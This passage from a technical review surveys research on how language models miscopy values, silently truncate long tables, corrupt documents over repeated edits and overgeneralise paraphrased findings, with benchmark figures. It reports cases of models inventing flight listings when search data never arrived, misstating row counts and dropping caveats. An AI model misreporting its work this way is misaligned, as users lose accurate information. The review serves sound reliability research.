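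In both experiments, the critic had the correct final answer, which no deployed system has, so the results show the best case. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a small model with 4 billion parameters, Critic-4B, to work without the answer, using Qwen3-8B responses that Sonnet 3.7 had labeled. Training raised its F1 score from 69.5% to 78.2% on 3,600 pieces of text from three models. F1 combines the share of flagged errors that are real with the share of real errors that the critic flags. Another version, trained on errors that a program had inserted into correct material, did worse than the untrained model on some unfamiliar data, so artificial errors seem to be a poor substitute for real ones.

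Having Critic-4B check the models' work reduced the error rate on WTQ from 14.04% to 10.08% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.04% to 30.59% for Distill-Qwen-7B. This is clearly better than the careful-reading instruction, but it requires additional model calls and most of the errors remain.

### One number in ten in research reports

The models in that study have at most a few tens of billions of active parameters, so the study doesn't show whether stronger models have the same problem. The best evidence on stronger models is a small audit in *DataSTORM* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) of a system that writes research reports from a large database and the web. The database records 1.6 million violent incidents and protests around the world. GPT-5 explored the data, and GPT-5.1 wrote, checked and polished the reports. Both are OpenAI models from 2025.

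An author of the study took 50 numerical claims from 18 reports and compared each with its query and the table that the query had returned:

| Question | Yes | Unsure | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the claim match the returned table? | 86% | 4% | 10% |
| Does the query answer the question? | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The audit found no query that retrieved substantively wrong evidence, but five of the 50 numbers didn't match the evidence. For these claims, restatement was less reliable than retrieval. This was not the case for most models in Soni's benchmark, where each task had a single expected value.

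One wrong number in ten is a lot for a document full of numbers, although Liu and colleagues present the result as a sign that the reports are well grounded. If a report contained 20 such claims and each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, only about one report in eight would be free of errors. The errors also remained after a model had checked each drafted section against its sources. But the audit covered only 50 claims, so the true rate could easily be anywhere between 4% and 21%, and it doesn't separate miscopied values from wrong cells or faulty arithmetic.

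### Values the table does not contain

The sales total of 3,335,492 is a derived value, meaning the model has to calculate it from other values, and any error in those values carries over. If the model misreads the North's revenue as 1,248,310 but adds correctly, it gets 3,299,492. It can also read and calculate correctly but use the wrong formula. The average shipped order is worth 152.73, the total revenue divided by all 21,839 orders. Averaging the three regional averages instead gives 152.92, and the manager can't tell from the number which method the model used.

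The addition itself is harder for a model than it looks, because models split long numbers into tokens that don't always match the places of the digits. As *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes, Qwen models use one token per digit, while OpenAI's recent open models and newer Llama models have tokens for every number of up to three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, Llama 3.1 8B forms these groups from the left. Databases usually return whole numbers without commas, so such a model would receive the revenue column as in the first row below:

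| Notation | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commas | 128 · 431 · 0 | 948 · 205 | 110 · 297 · 7 |
| With commas | 1 · 284 · 310 | 948 · 205 | 1 · 102 · 977 |

Without commas, the North's 128 stands for 1.28 million and the South's 948 for 948 thousand, so the model can't simply add group to group. Commas align the groups by place value. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested both notations on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found that commas made their arithmetic much more accurate. The gap was smaller for larger models, so commas may matter little for current ones.

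Language models can represent the values of number tokens precisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, the lists of values that represent tokens inside a model, and recovered the numbers from them with near-perfect accuracy in a range of open models. The remaining imprecision still explained a large part of the models' mistakes in elementary arithmetic, and correcting the embeddings reduced those mistakes.

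Developers can avoid much of this by doing the arithmetic in the database. If the sales query groups its rows with `GROUP BY ROLLUP (region)`, many databases add a row with the overall total, and the model only has to copy it. DataSTORM similarly attaches the minimum, maximum, median and mean of each numerical column to the tables its query agent returns. It does this to draw the model's attention to interesting patterns, and does not measure the effect on arithmetic errors.

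### Why a model writes the wrong value

The research on number tokens concerns arithmetic, but the way a number is split into tokens could affect copying too. A database would return the Chicago arrest count as 2158897, which a model that groups digits from the left splits into 215 · 889 · 7. To write it with commas, the model has to produce 2 · 158 · 897, which shares no group with the original, so it has to regroup the digits instead of copying token by token. The wrong answer, 2,158,806, differs from the correct count only in the last group.

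Awkward tokens may make a slip more likely, but something else must determine whether it happens. The same model later copied 289 numbers out of 289, presumably with the same tokens, and Qwen3-8B read 0.714 as 0.704 even though it has one token per digit.

Yang and colleagues attribute errors in choosing the cell to the structure of tables, which contain many similar rows and columns. In the medal table, 7 and 3 are both small numbers in the Soviet Union's row, and only their positions show which is gold and which is silver. A model has to tell such cells apart through attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens to compute the next one. In preliminary experiments, the model made fewer errors when the researchers increased its attention to the whole table just before it quoted a value. This suggests the model had not been attending to the table enough, but the researchers did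 not run the experiment at scale.

A model can also copy from its own draft. In an example from Yang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to count first places in a cycling table with 20 rows. It skipped one row and counted 16 instead of 17. It then checked itself repeatedly, even changing how it numbered the rows, but reproduced the same 19-row list each time.

Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, suggests a possible mechanism from tests on three very small models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The models received school-level arithmetic problems with worked solutions and had to write only the final answer. When Liu added a wrong number at the end of a correct solution, in a phrase such as "the answer is", the Qwen and Llama models copied it 87% to 95% of the time. The wording mattered as well as the position, since a bare number at the end misled them only 45% and 26% of the time.

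The wrong number also kept the models from using what they could work out. Given correct steps but a wrong number in place of the answer, the Qwen model was right 7.6% of the time. The model was right 39.9% of the time when Liu cut the solution off before the answer, leaving no final number to copy.

A small model could make a similar mistake with the sales total. It might add the North and South figures, write down 2,232,515, and then report this subtotal as the total for all three regions. When Liu tested subtotals as misleading final numbers, the Qwen model copied them 86% of the time and the Llama model 25%.

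This finding may not apply widely. The third small model, from Google's Gemma family, copied the added wrong number only 12% to 19% of the time in the trials where the test worked properly for it. Among larger models, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters copied it 9.5% of the time and a Llama model with 8 billion between 4.5% and 31.7%. Liu also found that when the small models wrote their own solutions, even their wrong answers nearly always matched the last number in the reasoning. But a model that made a mistake early and then accurately restated the final result of its calculation would show the same pattern. None of the experiments involved a table or a tool, so positional copying is a plausible cause of errors in small models' restatements but still needs a direct test.

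## Re-emitting long tables and lists

If the sales manager asks for every unpaid invoice in the North, the model has to write out a whole table instead of a single figure, and each value in it is another chance for an error. Suppose the model copies each value correctly with probability q and errors occur independently of each other. The probability that all N values are correct is then

P(all correct) = q^N

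A model that makes one error in a thousand values has q = 0.999. A table of 74 rows with 15 fields each contains 1,110 values, and 0.999^1110 is about 0.33, so two out of three such tables would contain at least one error. The same calculation for other tables with 15 fields gives:

| Rows | Values | All correct at q = 0.999 | All correct at q = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 93% | 99% |
| 25 | 375 | 69% | 96% |
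| 74 | 1,110 | 33% | 89% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 22% | 86% |
| 200 | 3,000 | 5% | 74% |

To get 99% of the 74-row tables entirely right, a model could make only one error in about 110,000 values. Accuracy that looks excellent on single values can therefore be far too low for whole tables.

The formula assumes that q stays the same throughout, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the model tries to write every value. Experiments with long lists contradict all three assumptions.

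### Lists of 100, 300 and 500 numbers

*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (Haque, Gupta and colleagues, January 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on almost pure copying. Each model received a list of decimal numbers and had to write Python code that contained all of them. A typical number was 56745205.12641613782888039275, which has no pattern that could help a model recover from a slip. A program then searched the code for each number as an exact string.

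| Numbers in the list | Average share reproduced | Perfect runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.46% | 909 of 2,200 |
| 300 | 15.65% | 0 of 2,200 |
| 500 | 7.12% | 0 of 2,200 |

The strongest model, gpt-oss-120b, departed furthest from the formula. It made no mistakes in about 200 runs of 100 numbers each, or about 20,000 numbers. The highest error rate consistent with that result is roughly one in 6,700, and at that rate the formula predicts that 93% of the 500-number lists would be perfect. None were, and on average the model reproduced only 35.87% of the numbers in those lists.

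A limit on output length may explain much of this. The best runs of gpt-oss-120b contained 269 numbers for a list of 300 and 271 for a list of 500. For the smaller gpt-oss-20b, the best runs contained 265 and 259. If copying slips were the main problem, these maximums would probably differ more between list lengths and between models. A cap of about 270 numbers would make a perfect list of 300 impossible. Haque and colleagues suspected a cap but couldn't confirm it because they had not recorded output lengths. The absence of perfect runs at 300 and 500 is therefore weak evidence about how well these models copy.

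The output contained none of the numbers in 45.19% of runs with 300 numbers and 56.50% of runs with 500, which an output cap doesn't explain. The median run of gpt-oss-20b reproduced 214 of 300 numbers, but a quarter of its runs reproduced none. Haque and colleagues attribute this to models losing their place in the list. Some models may also have received only part of a long input, which would have the same effect.

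The results for 100 numbers are easier to interpret, because several models often completed the list. They allow a direct test of whether errors are independent. The third column below applies the q^N formula to each model's average accuracy:

| Model | Numbers reproduced | Perfect runs if errors were independent | Perfect runs observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.85% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.69% | 73% | 94.5% |
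| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.67% | 72% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 97.38% | 7% | 94.5% |

Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the formula, with occasional errors spread across many runs. DeepSeek-R1 usually copied the whole list perfectly but lost a large part of it in the remaining runs. Someone who tried DeepSeek-R1 on a few lists would probably see no errors and might wrongly conclude that it was safe to use.

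### Losing the place in a list

Errors cluster partly because a model that loses its place can get many values wrong at once. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two ways a model could find the next item to copy.

A model copying a list could use position to find the next token. If the list is n tokens long and b tokens of other text separate it from the copy, each copied token comes n + b places after its original. This always works, but the distance changes with the length of the list, so the model has to calculate it for each copy.

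The model could also keep its place by matching the last few tokens it has written to the same sequence in the input, then writing whatever comes next there. This works well for varied text but can fail when a sequence occurs more than once. Suppose the fourth and ninth rows of a flight table both end in "7,500 points, economy, nonstop". After writing the fourth row, the model might continue with the tenth, so its table would omit five rows but contain only real values.

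Wen and colleagues conclude that models use a mixture of both methods. They tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings made by repeating a short block up to a length of 1,000 tokens and then changing some tokens at random. The more repetitions the researchers left intact, the less often the models copied the string correctly. In small models the researchers trained themselves, the attention patterns showed traces of both methods.

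In a more practical test, the same three models had to reformat a list of 200 to 500 measurements as a Python list without changing any values. All three failed on a substantial share of lists that were well within their input limits. Accuracy fell as the lists grew, often to well below 50%. These models are much stronger than those in the January test, so the problem is not limited to small or old models.

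However, the researchers deliberately chose repetitive data, with measurements that rose and fell in regular waves. The failure rates therefore don't carry over to ordinary tables, where a customer name or invoice number makes each row distinct. But columns such as status, date and price do repeat a lot, so ordinary tables probably fall somewhere between this data and data with no repetition.

Ordinary training apparently fails to teach language models a reliable way to copy, even though their architecture seems to allow it. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can copy strings of zeros and ones by position with only two layers, up to a length that depends on the size of its parameters. With one layer and standard position encoding, it can't copy every string of up to five symbols. Current models have many more than two layers.

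Some tokens are also more likely to be miscopied than others. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce exact passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random keys. For each token, they compared the model's score for the correct token with its score for the strongest alternative. Qwen3-8B usually scored the correct token much higher, and its errors were concentrated where the difference was small. In one random key, for example, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" but copied everything around it correctly.

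Many of the thin margins were at the end of a passage, where the model could either stop or continue. Sometimes it continued past the end, and in one case it stopped after the first sentence of a laboratory procedure it was supposed to extract. The model faces a similar choice after each row of a table, so a 74-row table gives it 73 chances to stop too early.

On contracts, Qwen3-8B reproduced the requested text exactly in 16.31% of cases, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 56.03%. After additional training on the task, Qwen3-8B reached 96.45%. The small model could evidently copy the words, so much of its original failure probably came from choosing the wrong text to include or formatting it incorrectly.

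### One travel agent, two ways to deliver a table

Hoang's November 2026 study measured the same problem with real tool results from AwardWise, a commercial agent that finds flights people can book with loyalty points. Hoang ran searches through the live system and saved all 9,809 records they returned, from 36 routes. Hoang could then test two designs on identical data by replaying the saved results.

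In the SYNTHESIS design, the model receives the whole table as input and writes it out again for the user. If the user then asks for morning departures only, the model picks out the rows itself and writes a new table. In BYPASS, the design AwardWise uses, software stores the records outside the model's input. The model only translates the request into filter settings, such as a range of departure times. Ordinary code applies the filter, and the rows reach the screen through a side channel, without the model rewriting them.

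The main test consisted of 24 scripted conversations, each run three times, with 339 scored answers per design. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right number of rows and every field that the scoring program compared was right. Most of the work used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Hoang repeated the test with three other models:

| Model | Correct with the side channel | Correct when the model rewrote the table |
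|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.3% | 45.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.9% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 17.4% |

Strict scoring makes the gap look larger than a count of wrong values would. With partial credit for correct fields, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 82.7% when it rewrote the table and 98.2% with the side channel. Strict scoring still makes sense here, because a traveler can't book a flight that is missing from the list and has no way of knowing it exists.

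To isolate the effect of size, Hoang gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the same search result, each time with the request "only afternoon departures". Six routes with three runs each gave 18 answers per size. The third column below shows the results we would expect if the model had a constant 96.4% chance of handling each row correctly, the rate that matches the result for five rows.

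| Rows the model received | Correct when the model rewrote the table | Expected at a constant rate | Correct with the side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 69% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 40% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 16% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 3% | 100% |

Except at 50 rows, the decline is close to what the simple formula predicts. Other kinds of error can produce a similar curve, so this doesn't show that the errors were independent slips. Each percentage is also quite uncertain, because there were only 18 answers per size.

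Long tables tend to appear in long conversations, so Hoang also varied table length and conversation length separately. When the table came first in the conversation, the model got tables of about 10 rows right 92% of the time, tables of about 70 rows 33% of the time, and tables of more than 170 rows never. Moving the same tables later in the conversation had no detectable effect. In conversations where the model had failed completely on a 194-row table, it still answered 9 of 10 questions about a 16-row table correctly.

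Stronger models could handle longer tables. On one route with 198 rows, GPT-4o-mini failed with fewer than 10 rows, Claude Haiku 4.5 collapsed between 10 and 25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash between 50 and 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined more gradually, from no errors up to 25 rows to 83% correct at 50, 67% at 100 and 50% at the full 198. Each size had only six runs, so these thresholds are rough. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones may well handle much longer tables.

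Rewriting a long table is also slow and expensive, because the model has to generate every token of it. The side-channel design cost about $0.012 per correct answer at every table size. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote tables of more than 100 rows, the cost per correct answer was $2.53, about 200 times as much. That figure comes from a single correct answer, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Rewriting was slightly cheaper for the smallest tables. At the largest size, rewriting took an average of 146 seconds per answer, and the side channel took about 3.4 seconds.

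### Real rows, wrong table

Hoang examined all 99 answers that failed in the size tests with the rewriting design. In 96 of them, the rows were real and their fields almost entirely correct, but the set of rows was wrong. In one conversation, the correct table had 74 rows and the model wrote 55 of them, with no sign that 19 were missing. On the Frankfurt to Bangkok route, 42 of the first 100 flights left in the afternoon, but the model listed 20, 30 and 34 in three runs.

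The formula q^N describes such errors badly because it assumes that each of the 1,110 values can go wrong independently. A model that stops after 55 rows omits 285 values at once. A developer can catch this by comparing the number of rows in the answer with the number in the tool result. Looking up each value of the answer in the tool result would miss the error, because the values in the 55 rows all match.

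Software has to count the rows, because the model's own count can be wrong or misleading. In some of the shorter tables, Gemini stated that there were 12 flights and listed 11, or stated 19 and listed 18. In 29 runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 summarized the result with the correct number of flights but left out the table.

An output cap is a less likely explanation here than in the January test. Hoang set no cap, although the providers' defaults still applied. The 55-row table was also properly formatted, and a cap would usually have cut it off mid-record. The model therefore seems to have ended the table itself. Haque and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and concise may discourage long, repetitive output, which would fit this behavior, but neither study tested this.

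In 25 of 943 answers, the model gave the right rows but damaged identifiers. For example, it changed the last flight number in a trip with several connecting flights from BR62 to BR68. In other cases it dropped a connecting flight or recombined parts of different trips. One answer contained 24 such errors in 103 rows. Counting rows doesn't catch these errors, so a developer would need to compare the values as well.

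The model invented whole tables only when the data the user asked about had never reached it. In one run, the agent failed to run a search for flights from London to Rome. When the user asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model listed two, BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500. The saved search result contained 27 matching flights, all for 7,500 points, and did not include either flight the model listed. When a search failed in the same way in the side-channel design, the user saw an empty table, which at least makes the problem obvious.

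The original instructions encouraged the model to invent tables by including examples in which it answered without searching. After Hoang corrected the instructions, the model invented tables only in runs where the data were still missing. The corrections did not stop it from shortening long tables.

The side-channel design also produced errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 26 answers wrong with it, 22 of them because of incorrect filter settings, which show the user real flights that don't match the request. Weaker models make more of these upstream errors, which is why a third of GPT-4o-mini's answers were wrong even though it never had to copy a row.

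The study covers one company's product and one kind of data, and Hoang works for that company. An experienced travel planner wrote the conversations, so they may not reflect what ordinary users ask. The program that determined the correct answers used the same filter code as the side-channel design, so a bug in that code could have favored that design. To guard against this, Hoang worked out the expected row counts by hand and checked all 99 failures against the saved data.

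The comparison also changes two things at once, because the side-channel design both removes the need for the model to rewrite rows and keeps the original records available for later questions. The test with 5 to 100 rows partly separates these effects, since it scored only the first filter request in each run, before the model could damage an earlier table. The collapse appeared there too, so rewriting alone is enough to cause it.

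After Hoang fixed several faults in the test, the score for rewritten tables fell by 6 percentage points on the conversations that had not changed, when it should have risen by about 4. The drop remains unexplained, but it doesn't change the main conclusion, because the difference between the designs was more than 33 points both before and after the fixes.

### When the next answer builds on a wrong table

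Users often ask follow-up questions about a table they just received. A model that keeps the conversation in its input can answer them from the original tool result or from the table in its earlier reply. If the sales assistant left the West out of that table, a total calculated from it will be too low.

After the model had shortened the 74-row flight table to 55 rows, the user asked for afternoon departures. There were 11, but the model listed 45, which Hoang interprets as an attempt to filter its own incomplete table. In the London conversation, the model filtered and sorted its two invented flights over five more turns.

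In the main test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewriting design failed 71.9% of the time right after a wrong answer and 31.4% of the time right after a correct one. This difference overstates the effect of earlier errors, because a conversation about a long table contains several hard questions in a row, and the model could fail each for the same reason.

Hoang got a better estimate by checking whether the rows in a wrong answer could have come from a table the model had written earlier. They could have in 53 of 177 traceable failures (30%). The real share is probably lower, since ambiguous cases counted as carried over, so most of the errors were new. The side channel prevents this kind of carry-over because the software applies each new filter to the stored records.

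Hoang had also expected errors to build up at an increasing rate during a conversation, and preregistered a test of this. The test found no acceleration, with failure rates of 57%, 58%, 60%, 39% and 55% for the first five scored answers. However, more than half of the first answers were already wrong, so the test could hardly have detected an acceleration.

### Documents edited 20 times

Carry-over is more serious when a model rewrites the same document many times. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of real documents, such as accounting ledgers, recipes and film subtitles, from 52 fields.

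Each test consists of an edit and its reversal. The model might first split a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in order of date. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. A program can therefore measure the damage by comparing the two, and nobody has to write a correct answer for each edit. If s is the original document and ŝ is the document after k interactions, the score is

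RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim measures how much of the content matches, from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate version of this measure for each field, so that reordering the ingredients of a recipe costs nothing but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 costs a lot. They chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Each interaction was a separate session, so errors could carry over only through the document itself.

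All 19 models lost content. The table shows scores for six of them, as percentages:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two interactions but 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would have missed the difference. The damage continued beyond 20 interactions. In a longer test with four OpenAI models, even the best, GPT 5.4, fell below 60 after 100 interactions.

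Individual documents usually deteriorated in jumps, not at the steady rate these averages suggest. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to round trips that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. Between these, the models often reproduced the document almost perfectly. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern on lists of 100 numbers, where most runs were perfect and a few went badly wrong.

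Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly altered it. If the same is true of tool results, counting rows will catch fewer of newer models' errors, and comparing values will matter more.

Document length also made a large difference. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 with documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1 with documents of about 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the disadvantage of long documents grew as the rewrites accumulated.

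Giving the models tools to edit files and run code did not help. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with the tools and 71.5 without them, and three older OpenAI models also did worse with them. In principle, a program could change only the relevant lines, but the models often wrote out whole files. The models did much better on Python code, which 17 of the 19 preserved almost completely.

These scores include errors other than copying mistakes, because many of the edits also require the model to classify entries, convert currencies or reorganize a document. A chat about a database result also rarely involves 20 successive rewrites. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a follow-up by the researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test with a simplified set of tools. It adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking the model's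 work, but gives no figures for the reduction.

Newer models did much better than older ones. After 20 interactions, the tested version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, while the tested version of GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5.

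## Paraphrasing retrieved passages

When a search returns prose instead of a table, the model usually paraphrases it because the user wants a short answer in plain words. Software can find a changed digit or count missing rows, but it can't check a paraphrase by matching text, because a faithful paraphrase may share few words with its source.

A paraphrase has to preserve who or what a claim is about, how large the effect was, under what conditions it held and how certain the source is. Suppose the sales manager asks what free delivery has done for the company, and a document search returns two notes:

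> Note 1: During an eight-week trial of free delivery, orders from returning customers in the North rose by 15%. A holiday promotion that ran at the same time may account for part of the increase.
>
> Note 2: The South introduced free delivery in July. Complaints there fell by a fifth over the summer.

Each of these answers stays close to the notes but changes the claim:

| What the manager reads | What changed |
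|---|---|
| "During an eight-week trial of free delivery, orders from returning customers in the North rose by 15%." | The model dropped the hedge about the promotion |
| "Orders in the North rose by 15% during the trial, though a promotion may explain part of this." | Returning customers became all customers |
| "Free delivery in the North and South brought 15% more orders and a fifth fewer complaints." | The model merged the notes, so both results seem to apply to both regions |
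| "Complaints in the South fell by a fifth because customers no longer paid for delivery." | The model added a cause |

The first answer contains nothing false, but the manager will probably credit free delivery with the whole increase. The second answer inflates the effect. If returning customers place 40% of the North's orders and nobody else ordered more, total orders rose by only 6%. On 8,412 orders a quarter, that is about 500 extra orders instead of about 1,260.

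Models widen claims in this way often enough that researchers write test texts to provoke the error. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, includes instructions for writing financial texts in which every claim applies only to a certain region, period or group of clients. A careless summary of such a text reports growth among one group of clients in one quarter as growth in general.

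Hedges may be getting rarer in scientific writing too. *SciZoom* (2026), a study of machine-learning papers, found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in abstracts after language models came into use. Models may be removing hedges from the drafts they edit, but authors may also have changed their own habits.

### Marking errors word by word

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built *RAGTruth*, an early large collection of paraphrasing errors. They gave six models 2,965 inputs and collected 17,790 responses. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, summarized news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that the source contradicted or didn't support, and a third review followed when their markings differed considerably.

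The annotators sorted the marked words into four types:

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people reached Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | A restaurant is so crowded that finding a table is a hassle | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
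| Subtle baseless information | A customer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 to 7 p.m. |

The conflicts are distortions, and the baseless information is embellishment. Embellishment was much more common, as it was in the tool conversations that Ivanov and colleagues studied. None of the four types covers omission, so a response that dropped a caveat could count as error-free.

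The models did far worse with structured data than with text. The table shows the share of responses with at least one marked error:

| Model | Answers from passages | News summaries | Descriptions from structured data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 29.1% | 29.8% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.6% | 5.7% | 26.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32.4% | 22.5% | 83.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 65.4% | 92.7% |

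Part of this gap comes from how the researchers treated empty fields. They took an empty field to mean "unknown", so if the data had no value for outdoor seating, for example, and the model wrote that the restaurant had none, they counted an error. Reading an empty search result as proof that nothing happened is the same mistake. Empty-field errors account for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked errors on this task. The remaining 145 are still more than the 51 it made when answering from passages or the 80 it made when summarizing news.

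The descriptions were also longer than the other responses, which gave more opportunities for errors, and their input included customer reviews as well as data fields. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of structured data. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

### Error rates for newer models

Vectara, which sells RAG software, has ranked models since 2023 by how faithfully they summarize documents. In late 2025 it replaced its 1,000 test articles with more than 7,700 harder ones from fields such as law, medicine and finance. Some are as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as a processor reference manual. Vectara prompts each model to use only the passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length.

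A detection model called HHEM, also made by Vectara, then scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and the published rate is the share of a model's summaries that do so, excluding refusals. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for complex articles and generally rose with article length.

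These rates date from late 2025, and several generations of models have appeared since. Vectara last updated the ranking in May 2026, according to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*.

A single unsupported claim can make a whole summary count as a failure, so the share of unsupported claims can be much lower than the share of failed summaries. If each summary contains ten claims and errors are independent, a 10% failure rate corresponds to about one unsupported claim in a hundred.

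It is unclear why a small model would do better than the leading ones. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* suggests that models which reason at length before answering stray from the source, and recommends turning reasoning off for summaries. Alternatively, stronger models may write more detailed summaries, which contain more claims that could be wrong. The rankings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

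The FACTS Grounding benchmark tests a wider range of tasks. Each example combines an instruction, a document and a user's request. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), three LLM judges first decided whether a response properly addressed the request, then checked whether the document supported the response. A response that failed the first check got no credit, however accurate it was, so a model couldn't score well by writing very little.

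Google DeepMind (2025) released a second version in December 2025 as part of a larger set of tests. The table below shows each model's failure rate, which is 100% minus its score in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. It also includes rates from the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which come from FaithJudge, an LLM judge that sees examples annotated by people.

| Model | FaithJudge | HHEM, new articles | FACTS Grounding, version 2 |
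|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.26% | – | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.65% | – | 25.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.94% | – | 54.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | – | Over 10% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | – | Over 10% | 45.3% |

The same model can fail 6% of the time on one test and 30% on another. The documents, tasks and graders differ, so a failure rate means little without the name of its test. The graders also make mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from Vectara itself, acknowledges that trained detectors and LLM judges still struggle to identify hallucinations.

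Scores are safer to compare within one test than across tests. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, a difference larger than the margins of error. On the part of the FACTS suite that tests what models know without a document, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher, 76.4% to 63.2%, so a model can evidently gain knowledge without getting better at keeping to a source.

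### Scientific findings without their limits

General faithfulness scores don't show which parts of a claim get lost. Peters and Chin-Yee studied one kind of loss in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They had ten models summarize 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, often several times, and compared the 4,900 summaries with the originals.

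The researchers counted a conclusion as generalized if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. They then checked whether the models' conclusions were broader than those in the original. One of the original studies reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that "every additional healthy lifestyle choice significantly lowers the risk", which turned an association found in a group of participants into a general causal claim.

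Another study found that a diabetes drug, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, whether or not they were taking certain other medicines. It had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes. The paraphrase omitted the doses, the duration and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a doctor would need.

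Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. The summaries contained many more:

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude. The researchers compare this to how people think of something more when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. An instruction to be accurate does not replace naming the details the summary must keep, such as the population, the dose and the tense.

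The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. Most people use these models through a website or an app, where they often can't change it.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for a professional digest. The models' summaries were more likely to generalize, with an odds ratio of 4.85. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated it as "five times more likely". Even careful paraphrases like these can overstate the difference, because an odds ratio doesn't compare probabilities. If 20% of the experts' summaries had generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean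 that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times as many.

### Three thousand answers about the news

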